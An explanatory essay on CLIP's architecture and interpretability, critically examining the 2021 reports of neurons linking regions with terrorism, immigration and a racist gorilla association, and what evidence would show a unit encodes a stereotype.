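# Social, regional and demographic associations in CLIP's internal units: what the evidence shows

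## How CLIP works and how its units are given meanings

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that match images with captions. OpenAI announced the first of them in January 2021. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors, or long lists of numbers. OpenAI trained the two encoders together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Two months later, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that some individual components of the image encoder responded both to a part of the world and to a stereotyped idea about it, such as the Middle East and terrorism. Readers need to know roughly how CLIP works to judge whether such a component is evidence of a biased model, because that depends on what the component responds to and how it affects the output.

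The question still matters in practice in 2026 because builders of other systems reuse encoders of this type. A chatbot that accepts pictures usually has a vision encoder in front of its language model. Yang, Tang and colleagues note in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) that this encoder determines what visual information the language model gets. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues call CLIP the default choice for this role in *Sparse CLIP* (2026). Successors such as SigLIP 2 still match images with captions but change the details of the training. Engineers also use the encoders directly. For example, *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) compares CLIP and SigLIP encoders, among others, as detectors of faked faces.

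This practice may be becoming less common, though. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models still use a pretrained encoder, but in its experiments an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did about as well for the same total compute. Kimi K3 already uses an encoder trained this way, and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model with no separate vision encoder.

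### Two encoders and a matching task

The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. For the image encoder Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tried five convolutional networks and three vision transformers. Whatever the design, both encoders finish with vectors that have the same number of entries, so an image and a text are directly comparable. The measure is cosine similarity. If $u$ is the vector of image $I$ and $v$ the vector of text $t$, then

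$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

Radford and colleagues gathered 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet and trained on them in batches of 32,768. Within a batch the model compares every image with every caption. That makes about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $N$ for the number of pairs in the batch. The loss, which training reduces, is

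$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The model learns the scale factor $\tau$, which is capped at 100. The method is called "contrastive" because it scores each correct pair relative to the wrong pairings in the batch.

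After training, anyone can turn the model into a classifier by writing captions for it. The user puts each category into a template such as "A photo of a {label}", the text encoder turns the results into vectors, and the prediction is the caption most similar to the image. This is zero-shot classification, so called because the model sees no training examples sorted into the user's categories. Suppose that a photograph of a husky gets the following similarities (the numbers are invented, the arithmetic is CLIP's with $\tau$ at 100):

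| Caption | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 88.0% |
| a photo of a wolf | 0.25 | 25 | 11.9% |
| a photo of a pizza | 0.20 | 20 | 0.1% |

The probability of "dog" is $e^{27}/(e^{27}+e^{25}+e^{20})$. A similarity gap of only 0.02 makes "dog" more than seven times as probable as "wolf". The probabilities must add up to 100% across the captions the user supplied, so removing "dog" from the list raises "wolf" to 99.3%, although neither the image nor its similarity to "wolf" has changed. A zero-shot probability therefore depends on which labels are in the list and how they are worded. OpenAI warned in its *CLIP* announcement that the classifiers can be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes take trial and error.

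### What captions demand of an image encoder

Before CLIP, researchers usually trained image models on pictures that people had sorted into fixed categories. ImageNet, the best-known such collection, took more than 25,000 workers to label 14 million images. These labels train a model to distinguish a Labrador from a beagle, but not one head of government from another, because no category depends on the second distinction.

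Internet captions are different because people write what they know as well as what they see. For example, a news photograph of a woman at a lectern might have a caption that identifies her as a finance minister, gives the country and mentions a budget vote. The picture shows a woman, a microphone and perhaps a flag. A batch of 32,768 pairs may well contain dozens of other people at microphones, so an encoder that registers only "person speaking" cannot pick out the right caption. An encoder that also registers the flag, the script on a banner or the woman's face has a much better chance, and training strengthens whatever helped. Goh and colleagues make the same argument about sport, where captioning a photograph taken in a stadium requires recognising the game and possibly the players.

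They add a second reason, which concerns the text encoder. Language models tend to group words by topic, so "blizzard" is nearer to "Canada" than "Vegemite" is. Because the two encoders are trained to produce matching outputs, either the text encoder loses these topic groupings or the image encoder develops visual counterparts to them. Goh and colleagues found that the image encoder develops the counterparts. Geography is an obvious candidate for such a topic, since weather, food, clothing, architecture and lettering all give hints about place.

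The training loss does not distinguish fair patterns in the data from unfair ones. If captions for street scenes from one region mention war more often than captions for similar scenes elsewhere, an encoder that represents the region and war as more closely related will match more pairs correctly. This is a reason to expect stereotyped associations in models of this kind, but it does not show which ones a given model has or what form they take.

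### Neurons, attention heads and sparse-autoencoder features

Researchers study smaller parts of the network to find out how CLIP turns pixels into a final vector. Here, "unit" means any internal component to which they assign a meaning.

Goh and colleagues focused on RN50x4, a fourfold enlargement of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, layer after layer, and each filter produces a map of how strongly its pattern appears at each location. Each map is called a channel, and each channel in RN50x4 is one neuron. The 2021 article surveys neurons from the last convolutional layer, which has about 2,560 of them.

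After that layer, attention pooling condenses the grid of locations into a single vector. It uses several attention heads in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to every location, takes the weighted sum of the activations there and passes on a transformed version of it. The convolutional encoders have attention heads only in this last step.

A neuron therefore influences the output through several heads at once, and what it contributes can differ between heads, so a single label per neuron is a simplification even where the label fits. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, split each neuron's contribution by head in a larger model from the same family as RN50x4. One neuron was most active for butterflies, but its contribution through one head was largest for butterflies on clothing. When they approximated each neuron's contribution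 with a single direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. Using one direction for each combination of neuron and head did not lower accuracy.

Most later work uses the vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It also adds an extra "class token", whose final state becomes the vector for the whole image. Each layer has an attention step, in which heads move information between tokens, and then a small network (an MLP) that processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. In this design, every layer has attention heads, and the neurons are the channels inside the MLPs. Because the architectures differ, a neuron in RN50x4 has no direct counterpart in a vision transformer.

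Attention heads and neurons also affect the output differently. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) found that the last four attention layers make nearly all of the direct contribution to the image vector. Because CLIP represents images and text in the same space, the researchers could describe a head by the captions that best account for the variation in its output. They named one head "Geo-locations" because its captions included "Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" and "Picture taken in Cyprus". Neurons contribute mostly indirectly, through the attention heads in later layers. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured these indirect effects and found that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

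Some information has no single neuron or attention head devoted to it. In its summary of the 2021 work, OpenAI says that CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes identify the neighbourhood, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information was represented by a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, or by something more complex.

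Sparse autoencoders are a method for finding such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, auxiliary network that takes an activation vector $x$ from inside CLIP and rewrites it as

$$x \approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $n_j$ is a fixed direction and $f_j(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and, at the same time, keeps most of the $f_j(x)$ at zero. Each direction with its strength is a feature. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders of this kind on the residual stream of a small CLIP vision transformer, at every layer. "Sparse" is relative here: they counted 300 to 700 active features for a single image patch, against 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2.

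Neurons are part of CLIP itself, but features also depend on the auxiliary network and the images used to train it. Joseph and colleagues took advantage of this by training some autoencoders on photographs of celebrities and others on pictures of birds, to get features suited to each task. The reconstruction is also inexact. When Qin and colleagues ran image classification on one autoencoder's reconstructions, accuracy dropped by one to two per cent.

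### The basic tools, and units with several meanings

A person, or more recently a program, labels a unit after examining what it responds to. How far to trust these labels is a separate question.

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to use dataset examples. The researcher runs a large collection of images through the encoder, keeps those that activate the unit most, and looks for what they have in common.

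Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a unit, without needing a collection of images. It starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation. When a unit responds to several kinds of image, the result tends to be a muddle or to show only one of them, so Goh and colleagues added a variant that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, architecture or text.

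Researchers can test a unit with images of printed words, a method specific to models like CLIP, whose image encoder has learned to read to some extent. They render thousands of English words as pictures and record which ones activate the unit. A test by Goh and colleagues shows how strongly the encoder reacts to lettering. When they overlaid the word "pizza" eight times on a photograph that the model had classified as a chihuahua, the model gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

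While these methods examine what goes into a unit, ablation tests how the unit affects the model's output. The researcher removes the unit's contribution, or replaces it with its average over many images (mean-ablation), and measures how the output changes, for instance by counting how many images the model now misclassifies. A small change is hard to interpret because, as Gandelsman and colleagues point out, many neurons in CLIP carry the same information, so others can make up for the missing one.

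The tools often show that a single unit responds to more than one kind of content. OpenAI's standard example is a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, the printed word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, which look very different but share a theme. Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts with no evident connection, such as ships and cars in one of the neurons that Gandelsman and colleagues describe. Goh and colleagues classed 18% of a sample of 50 neurons as polysemantic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) checked features from sparse autoencoders against a large study of human judgements and found that they were much closer to having a single meaning than CLIP's own neurons.

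The line between the two cases is not sharp, because whether a link is evident depends on the viewer. Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The only visible link is the spelling, and they could not rule out coincidence. A neuron that responds to both a region and a stereotype about it is similarly hard to classify, because a viewer familiar with the stereotype will readily see the two as one theme.

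## The units reported in 2021

Goh and colleagues published their article on 4 March 2021 in *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, and OpenAI released a shorter blog post alongside it. The claims about terrorism, immigration and race fill only a few sentences across the two texts, and their wording varies between passages. Some of what seems peculiar about these units is true of most neurons in the same layer, so the claims are easier to judge after looking at the whole catalogue.

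### The catalogue

The team examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, concentrating on RN50x4, a mid-sized one. They labelled each neuron they displayed after looking at feature visualizations and hundreds of images that activated it, and they sorted the neurons by hand into families. These include public figures, emotions, religions, traits such as age and gender, holidays, brands, art styles and colours.

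The researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons to estimate how much of the layer people can interpret. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable and 9 (18%) polysemantic but with interpretable parts, and found no meaning for the other 3. The 95% confidence interval for the 76% is 64% to 88%. It accounts for the small sample, but not for the chance that other people would have judged the same neurons differently.

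A label names what activates the neuron most. Most of these neurons also respond, more weakly, to related things. A Barack Obama neuron fires for Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron fires for pictures of breakfast. The Donald Trump neuron fires for Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and its activation drops well below zero for Martin Luther King Jr. and for rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues therefore think of the neurons as something like topics. They avoid the term "concept neurons", which neuroscientists have used for similar cells in the brain, because it might lead people to read too much into the neurons.

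A terrorism neuron that also responds to a region is behaving as neurons in this layer usually do. The mechanism may be the same one that links mornings with breakfast, but this association could harm people.

### Region neurons

A region neuron responds to many kinds of content tied to one part of the world. Goh and colleagues list country and city names, architecture, well-known public figures, distinctive clothing, wildlife, local non-Roman scripts, and faces of the region's most common ethnicity. Many region neurons also respond to their region on a world map, even without labels. The response seems strongest around recognisable coastlines, such as the Gulf of Guinea for Africa or the Gulf of Carpentaria for Australia.

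Two items on that list, faces and script, matter especially for stereotypes. The article describes a family of neurons for personal traits but reports that ethnicity tends to show up in region neurons instead. If a region neuron also responds to crime or war, the link may therefore extend to people who merely look as though they come from the region. The article also reports that the model recognises Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing and activates the matching region neurons, but it found no case where the model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. A bakery sign and a political banner in Arabic would both activate a region neuron because of their script.

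The regions these neurons respond to range in size from a hemisphere to part of a country. A Northern Hemisphere neuron responds to moose, bears, coniferous forest and the top third of a world map, and another neuron responds to the US West Coast. Neurons for large areas often do not fire when a more specific one applies. For example, the general United States neuron mostly does not fire for the names of American cities, although the Europe neuron fires for the names of European ones.

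The number of neurons that count as regional depends on the criterion used. Goh and colleagues listed geographic words: place names, the matching adjectives and names for inhabitants, and currencies. For each neuron, they then found the five English words that activated it most when shown as pictures. In RN50x4, all five words were on the list for 64 neurons, or 2.5%. In the other models, the share was between 2% and 4%.

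This rule is easy to repeat, but it misses neurons whose top words only suggest a place, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" therefore groups neurons by how many of their five words were geographic and estimates what fraction of each group was really regional. A fairly conservative definition gave about 4% of all neurons, or roughly 100 in RN50x4, and a more liberal one gave as much as 8%. The difference comes from borderline cases, including neurons that have a region only as a secondary subject, such as the terrorism and immigration neurons.

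About 4% of the regional neurons represent parts of Africa, which by the authors' figures has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. The authors had expected worse, because OpenAI trained CLIP only on English text. They were struck that RN50x4 has neurons for three different parts of Africa rather than one for the whole continent. By contrast, some Western countries have their own neuron, or several for different parts of the country. There are only about 100 regional neurons, so 4% is about four neurons, and one more or one fewer would change the figure by about a percentage point. The authors also warn that the model can represent individual African countries through combinations of neurons.

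The regions that have their own neurons vary between models, apparently in part by chance. Every model examined has an Australia neuron, but not every model has one for the United Kingdom, and some have several Africa neurons while others have only one. How often a place appears in the training data does not fully explain these differences. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" speculates that chance plays a larger role when a place fits naturally into a bigger category. A Europe neuron can cover the UK, for example, but Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no similar larger category.

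The same variation affects what one can conclude about stereotypes. Goh and colleagues report that Donald Trump is the only person with a neuron in every model they examined. They don't report how many models have the terrorism or immigration neurons. If all four do, the training data very likely produces these neurons each time. If only one does, the other models might still have the same associations, spread over many neurons where this kind of search would not find them.

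### Neurons with a region as a second subject

Goh and colleagues call a neuron "secondarily regional" if it mainly responds to a non-geographic subject but also fires weakly for a related part of a world map. Their harmless examples are an entrepreneurship neuron that fires for California and a cold neuron that fires for the Arctic. There is also an angel neuron that responds to California and to the words "Los Angeles", presumably because "Angeles" contains "angel".

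"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also describes neurons whose links "seem Americentric or even racist". One responds mainly to immigration but also to Latin America, and another responds mainly to terrorism but also to the Middle East. A combination of the neurons that respond to Russia on a map also responds strongly to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that American white nationalists adopted and that Russia allegedly promoted. The paper describes this as Russia as the US understands it, because Russians would probably not regard Pepe as a symbol of their country.

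A neuron's weak response to part of a map is weak evidence that the neuron is associated with that region, because it might fire there by accident. "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" acknowledges this and recommends checking that the neuron fires for the same region on several different maps and responds to the names of countries or cities there. It does not give the results of these checks for the terrorism neuron or the immigration neuron.

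The article lists some of the words that activate the terrorism neuron when shown as pictures. They include "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror", "Afraid", "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". This is the most concrete evidence in the article for any of the disputed units, and it supports a link with a religion better than a link with a region, because none of the seven words is a place name. "Horror" and "Afraid" also suggest that the neuron's main subject may be broader than terrorism, perhaps frightening violence in general. The article gives no comparable list for the immigration neuron.

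The team studied a few other neurons much more thoroughly. For the Trump neuron, a "mental illness" neuron and one of the Africa neurons, co-author Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to find out what activates each neuron at different strengths. The team did not do this for the terrorism and immigration neurons. They did test the terrorism association by measuring how similarly the whole layer responds to pictures of the words "Terrorist" and "Muslims", and concluded that the association is not an illusion created by a single neuron.

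It is also unclear how typical these units are. The blog post describes many of the associations the team found as apparently benign and several as potentially harmful, but neither text reports a systematic search. Readers can't tell from the article whether the harmful cases are three of ten secondary links or three of several hundred.

### One unit under several names

The two texts use different labels for what may be the same units:

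| Passage | Terrorism | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, blog post | "Middle East" neuron (1895) with an association with terrorism | "immigration" neuron (395) that responds to Latin America |
| Goh and colleagues, introduction | "terrorism"/"Islam" neuron | "Immigration"/"Mexico" neuron |
| Goh and colleagues, on region neurons | terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East | immigration neuron that responds to Latin America |
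| Goh and colleagues, on bias | "terrorism/Islam" neuron | "illegal immigration" neuron that selects for Latin American countries |

The article's terrorism labels almost certainly refer to one neuron. Its passage on bias mentions a "terrorism/Islam" neuron and refers back to the discussion of region neurons, where the only neuron that fits is the one that responds to the Middle East.

It is less certain that this neuron is number 1895. The article's text gives no number for it, and the article covers four models, while the blog post's numbers are for RN50x4. 1895 is still the most likely number, because the blog post summarises the article and the article's text mentions no other Middle East neuron linked to terrorism. The match is closer for immigration, because the blog post describes neuron 395 in nearly the same words as the article's passage on region neurons.

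If 1895 is the terrorism neuron, the two texts give it different main subjects. If the main subject is the Middle East, a photograph of a market in Amman should activate the neuron strongly, and anything the neuron adds to the match with captions about terrorism would affect ordinary scenes from the region. If the main subject is terrorism, photographs of bombings should activate it strongly and the market only a little. Both would be objectionable, but a Middle East neuron with this association would affect many more pictures of people who have nothing to do with violence. Measuring how strongly the neuron responds to each kind of picture would show which description is correct, but neither text reports such a measurement.

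Responding to Islam is also different from responding to the Middle East. Indonesia has more Muslims than any country in the Middle East, where millions of Christians live. A neuron that responds to the word "Muslim" might respond to a photograph of a mosque in Jakarta, but one that responds to the Middle East should not.

"Illegal immigration" is a stronger label than "immigration" because it adds an accusation. English-language captions could easily connect immigration with Latin America without hostility, for example in news about visas or in family histories. The stronger label would be better supported if the neuron responded more to border fences and arrests than to passports and citizenship ceremonies, but the article's text describes no images of either kind for this neuron. "Mexico" and "Latin America" also differ, since a neuron that responds only to Mexico would not show an association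 with Argentina.

Such slips also occur on subjects that are not sensitive. The 2021 paper examines its "East Africa" neuron more closely, but the caption of the resulting plot describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", the name of a West African country.

Kahn (2021), in *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, reported in *Fortune* that the "Middle East" neuron fired for images and words associated with the region and for those associated with terrorism. Kahn's description is more specific than the blog post, which mentions an association but does not describe what activated the neuron. Kahn also leaves out Islam, the link that the article documents best.

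### Neuron 1257

Neuron 1257, which the blog post covers in one sentence, fires for both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compares this with earlier photo-tagging incidents in other models and calls those incidents unacceptable. Kahn links the comparison to Google's image-classification systems. Comparing Black people to apes is an old racist insult, so a product that even rarely confused the two would do serious harm.

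The article's text does not discuss this neuron. Neither text reports how strongly each kind of picture activates it, whether other dark animals or objects also activate it, or how it responds to people with light skin. At least two explanations are therefore possible, and both could be true. The neuron may respond to a visual property the pictures share, such as a dark face or a certain range of colours. It may also reflect the insult itself, which the model could have learned from captions on the internet.

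Goh and colleagues discuss a similar question about a neuron in an older network, InceptionV1, that responds to cars and to the heads of cats. Feature visualization produced a complete cat's head, whiskers included, as well as the metal and corners of a car. They concluded that the neuron responds to two separate things, and not just to a shared feature such as the similar look of headlights and cats' eyes. The same test on neuron 1257 might show whether it represents people and gorillas separately or only something they have in common, but it would not show where the link came from.

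The comparison with photo tagging also needs care, because those incidents were wrong labels on real photographs, while the blog post describes an internal response of neuron 1257 and does not report any wrong label that it caused.

### The authors' cautions

The article's section on region neurons begins by warning that the model's representations come from the internet and may reflect prejudices, stereotypes and colonialism, and that describing them is not endorsing them. Elsewhere, the article lists neurons closely related to age, gender, race, religion, sexual orientation, disability, mental health, pregnancy and parenthood. Anti-discrimination law protects many of these characteristics.

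"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" states that a neuron for a sensitive topic does not necessarily make a network prejudiced. Its example is a "toxic" neuron that responds to hate speech and sexual content. This neuron might help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. A network without such a neuron might be worse at recognising hate speech, and that would not make it fairer. The paper still treats these neurons as a warning sign for a wide range of possible biases, because their secondary responses may reflect prejudice or later parts of the model may use them in a biased way.

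The authors call one unit an "LGBT neuron" because it responds to the Pride flag, rainbows and pictures of words like "LGBT". They stress that they see no evidence that CLIP can infer anyone's sexual orientation from their face, which a reader who saw only the label might assume.

The researchers acknowledged that they sometimes lacked the cultural knowledge to interpret a neuron. When a feature visualization for a South African neuron contained the word "Imbewu", they had to look it up to learn that it was a television drama. They suspected that the other Africa neurons differed in interesting ways but could not tell how. The same limit applies to the stereotyped units, because one team at an American company wrote all the labels. People from the Middle East or Latin America might have noticed other content in the same pictures.

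OpenAI was firmer in the blog post, where it wrote that the biases would probably remain in the system whether developers fine-tuned the model or used it as it was, with effects that might be visible or nearly invisible. It gave no measurements to support this prediction. Gabriel Goh, who led the research, told Kahn that "you definitely see a lot of stereotyping in the model". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought a relatively small number of extra training examples, designed to break an inappropriate correlation, might correct it. Both remarks attribute the stereotypes to the whole model, which goes further than the article's warning about what such neurons might do.

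### Checking the 2021 labels

The article's page in *Distill* lists three anonymous peer reviews without reproducing them, but readers could check claims about individual neurons in Microscope. OpenAI had built this online catalogue of neurons in well-known vision models for that purpose. With the 2021 article, the company added feature visualizations, dataset examples and matching texts for every neuron in RN50x4, including 395, 1257 and 1895.

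At least one outside group used Microscope. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critique of large image-and-caption datasets, has an appendix on neuron 1543 in the same network. The neuron's Microscope record contained a feature visualization, dataset examples from public collections, and about thirty text strings that a search had found to match the neuron best. All three were plainly sexual. The neuron is very probably the one that Goh and colleagues label "erotic", since nearly the same text string appears in both places. The two teams interpreted the neuron the same way, but they relied on the same tools and the content left little room for doubt. A neuron that mixes a region with a stereotype would be a harder test of whether separate teams agree.

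The public dataset examples for neuron 1543 came from ImageNet and from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. Goh and colleagues could use held-out images from the same source as CLIP's training data for their own detailed studies, but OpenAI has not published that data. ImageNet consists largely of animals and objects, so it may contain few pictures that would reveal a response to terrorism or immigration.

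OpenAI's page introducing Microscope has no notice that the catalogue has closed. Researchers can generate new records for any neuron without the catalogue, because OpenAI also released the weights of RN50x4 and helps maintain the open-source library that produced the visualizations.

*Beyond Anecdotal Evidence* (Bocini, 2025), a master's thesis, returns to the same layer of RN50x4, provides a new browser for its 2,560 neurons and tests ten of them in detail. The tests examined how well each neuron separates its supposed subject from other images, how much the model's output vector moves when the neuron is switched off or doubled, how stable its response is when the images are degraded, and whether people recognise the subject in the images that activate it.

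All ten neurons scored almost exactly 1, the maximum, for separating their subject from other images, so that test alone could not distinguish between them. When Bocini averaged all four scores, clear differences appeared. The average of the three scores that did not use human judgements still predicted what people would recognise better than the separation score did, though ten neurons is a small sample.

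Bocini selected these neurons because they responded strongly to one subject. The dispute over the 2021 units is about whether they also respond to a second, which a high separation score would not rule out. If the comparison images included no mosques, a terrorism neuron could distinguish pictures of attacks from pictures of dogs and furniture almost perfectly and still respond to mosques.

Bu and Gandelsman label neurons without a human interpreter by finding the English words that best match what each neuron contributes to the output. They studied two larger networks, where neuron 1895 is unrelated to the 2021 unit with that number, so their results do not bear directly on the 2021 units. Automated labels also would not necessarily settle the argument. For one neuron whose top images show people, the leading words were "smileys", "masterpieces" and "affiliated".

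## What it means for a unit to encode a stereotype

Kahn presented the 2021 findings to readers of *Fortune* as a demonstration that researchers can uncover hidden biases in neural networks. A neuron that responds to both the Middle East and terrorism certainly looks like a bias. But the response is a fact about activations, while bias concerns how a model treats people. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with roughly five premises:

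1. The unit responds to a social group, or to a region that stands for one, and also to some concept.
2. Both responses come from one connection that the model learned. They did not end up in the same unit for separate reasons.
3. The connection is a stereotype about the group, and not a neutral topic that happens to involve it.
4. The model uses the connection when it produces outputs.
5. That use can harm members of the group.

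Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. For the terrorism neuron, the evidence in the 2021 article runs out before the end of the list:

| Premise | Evidence it needs | Evidence for the terrorism neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | Activations for many pictures of the group, of the concept and of neither | Seven printed words and part of a map |
| One learned connection | A link that survives when spelling, colour and other surface similarities are gone | A similarity between two printed words across the whole layer |
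| A stereotype | Responses to ordinary members of the group in scenes that have nothing to do with the concept | None reported |
| The model uses it | A change in output when someone alters the unit | None reported |
| Its use can harm | Worse results for members of the group in a realistic task | None reported |

Disproving a premise does not show that the model is unbiased or harmless, though. CLIP can produce biased outputs with no single unit responsible, just as it can recognise San Francisco without a San Francisco neuron. It can also cause harm without having learned a connection between two things. If neuron 1257 fires for dark-skinned people and for gorillas only because both kinds of picture contain dark faces, the model has not learned to link the two, but a photo app that relied on the neuron could still label a dark-skinned person as a gorilla. Knowing whether the model learned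 a connection mainly helps explain where a problem came from and how to fix it.

### Information, association, use and harm

Saying that a unit "encodes" a stereotype could mean any of four things. The unit may carry information about a group, so that its activation helps predict whether a picture involves that group. The model may associate the group with a concept, so that pictures of the group score higher for the concept than comparable pictures of other people. The model may use the association, so that some output would be different without it. Or the model's outputs may disadvantage members of the group relative to other people.

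A unit can carry information about a group without linking the group to anything unpleasant, as a headscarf neuron does for many Muslim women. A unit can also encode an unpleasant association that does no harm in a particular use. An association between Iraq and war makes no difference to an app that identifies crop diseases. If a historian searches an archive for photographs of the 2003 invasion, the model may well use the association to return better results.

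Carrying information is a very weak criterion for representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and distinguish states that carry information from states that a system could use and states that it does use. On the loosest conception, anything that depends statistically on something else represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. By that standard, a large share of CLIP's neurons probably represent the Middle East, because the region's light, buildings and lettering affect so many of them.

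Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposes three criteria and a test for each. The first is information, which Harding measures as

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

Here $Z$ is a property of the input, such as whether a photograph comes from the Middle East, $h$ is the pattern of activations, and $H$ is uncertainty. The formula gives how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. In practice, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property.

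The second criterion is use. Harding's test is to reduce the information about one property, leave the information about other properties alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In one of Harding's examples, a language model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two to about 50% each. A shift from "is" to "was" would mean the researcher had damaged something else. A similar test of CLIP might use a photograph of a market in Amman. If CLIP uses a stereotype about the region, removing the information about region should lower the photograph's similarity to captions about attacks and barely affect its similarity to "a street market". If both fall together, the test gives little evidence about stereotypes.

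Harding's third criterion is that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Baker and colleagues explain why carrying information is not enough to meet it. Suppose a brain area responds the same way to faces and electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area correctly represents "a face or an outlet". Its response to an outlet is a mistake only relative to a task, such as identifying other people. Likewise, a neuron that responds to both the Middle East and terrorism correctly detects "the Middle East or terrorism", and it can be wrong only once someone specifies what it is for.

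CLIP can be judged on at least two tasks. OpenAI trained it to match pictures with captions from the internet, and moving a street scene from Baghdad slightly closer to captions about bombings may make those matches more accurate on average. But if a content moderator uses CLIP to check whether the same picture shows violence, the shift is an error.

Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion belongs in the definition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that a general account of representation should not be relative to a task. On that view, a unit could represent a stereotype without misrepresenting anything, and any objection would have to be about how the model uses that representation. I think the practical difference is small, because either way an auditor has to name an application before calling an output wrong.

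 The dispute matters less for audits than for philosophy.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) hold that what an internal state represents depends on both what causes it and what it causes, and they warn that loose standards allow too many claims about representation. The 2021 labels for the terrorism and immigration neurons are based only on causes, namely the words and map regions that raise the neurons' activation.

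In one of the examples in Harding's paper, GPT-3 is given "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and answers that the patient was unwell. With "he" in place of "she", it answers that the doctor was. Perhaps the model represents doctors as male. That internal representation is a hypothesis to explain odd answers that had already been observed, whereas Goh and colleagues found the terrorism neuron's response first, without a biased output for it to explain.

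Establishing harm takes a further step. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what a system does from its effects in the world, such as reinforcing a hierarchy between social groups. OpenAI warned of "representational harm" from CLIP's associations, such as denigrating a group. This differs from allocative harm, where a system denies people something like a job or a loan. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (2024) argues that representational harms may have equally serious consequences, including hate crimes and lowered self-confidence. So the last premise does not require that anyone lose a job or a loan, but it does require an output that reaches somebody, because an activation that changes no output cannot denigrate anyone.

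### When an association is a stereotype

Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as characterising the members of a group as similar to one another and different from other people, and treating the characteristic as a mark of really belonging to the group. The characteristic can be negative, positive or neutral, so an unpleasant subject does not make an association a stereotype. They wrote the definition for the outputs of language systems. A neuron makes no statements, so it can at most contribute to an output that fits the definition.

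Neuron 1257 fits better in the separate category of demeaning, which covers dehumanising associations, because confusing a person with a gorilla is an insult whether or not it implies anything about what the person's group is typically like.

The direction of an association also matters under this definition. "People from the Middle East are violent" is a stereotype, a claim about people. "Many of the attacks in the news happen in the Middle East" is a claim about attacks, so it isn't one. In a hypothetical collection of a million captioned pictures, 10,000 are from the region, 2,000 are about attacks, and 200 are both. Then 10% of the attack pictures come from the region, but only 2% of the region's pictures are about attacks.

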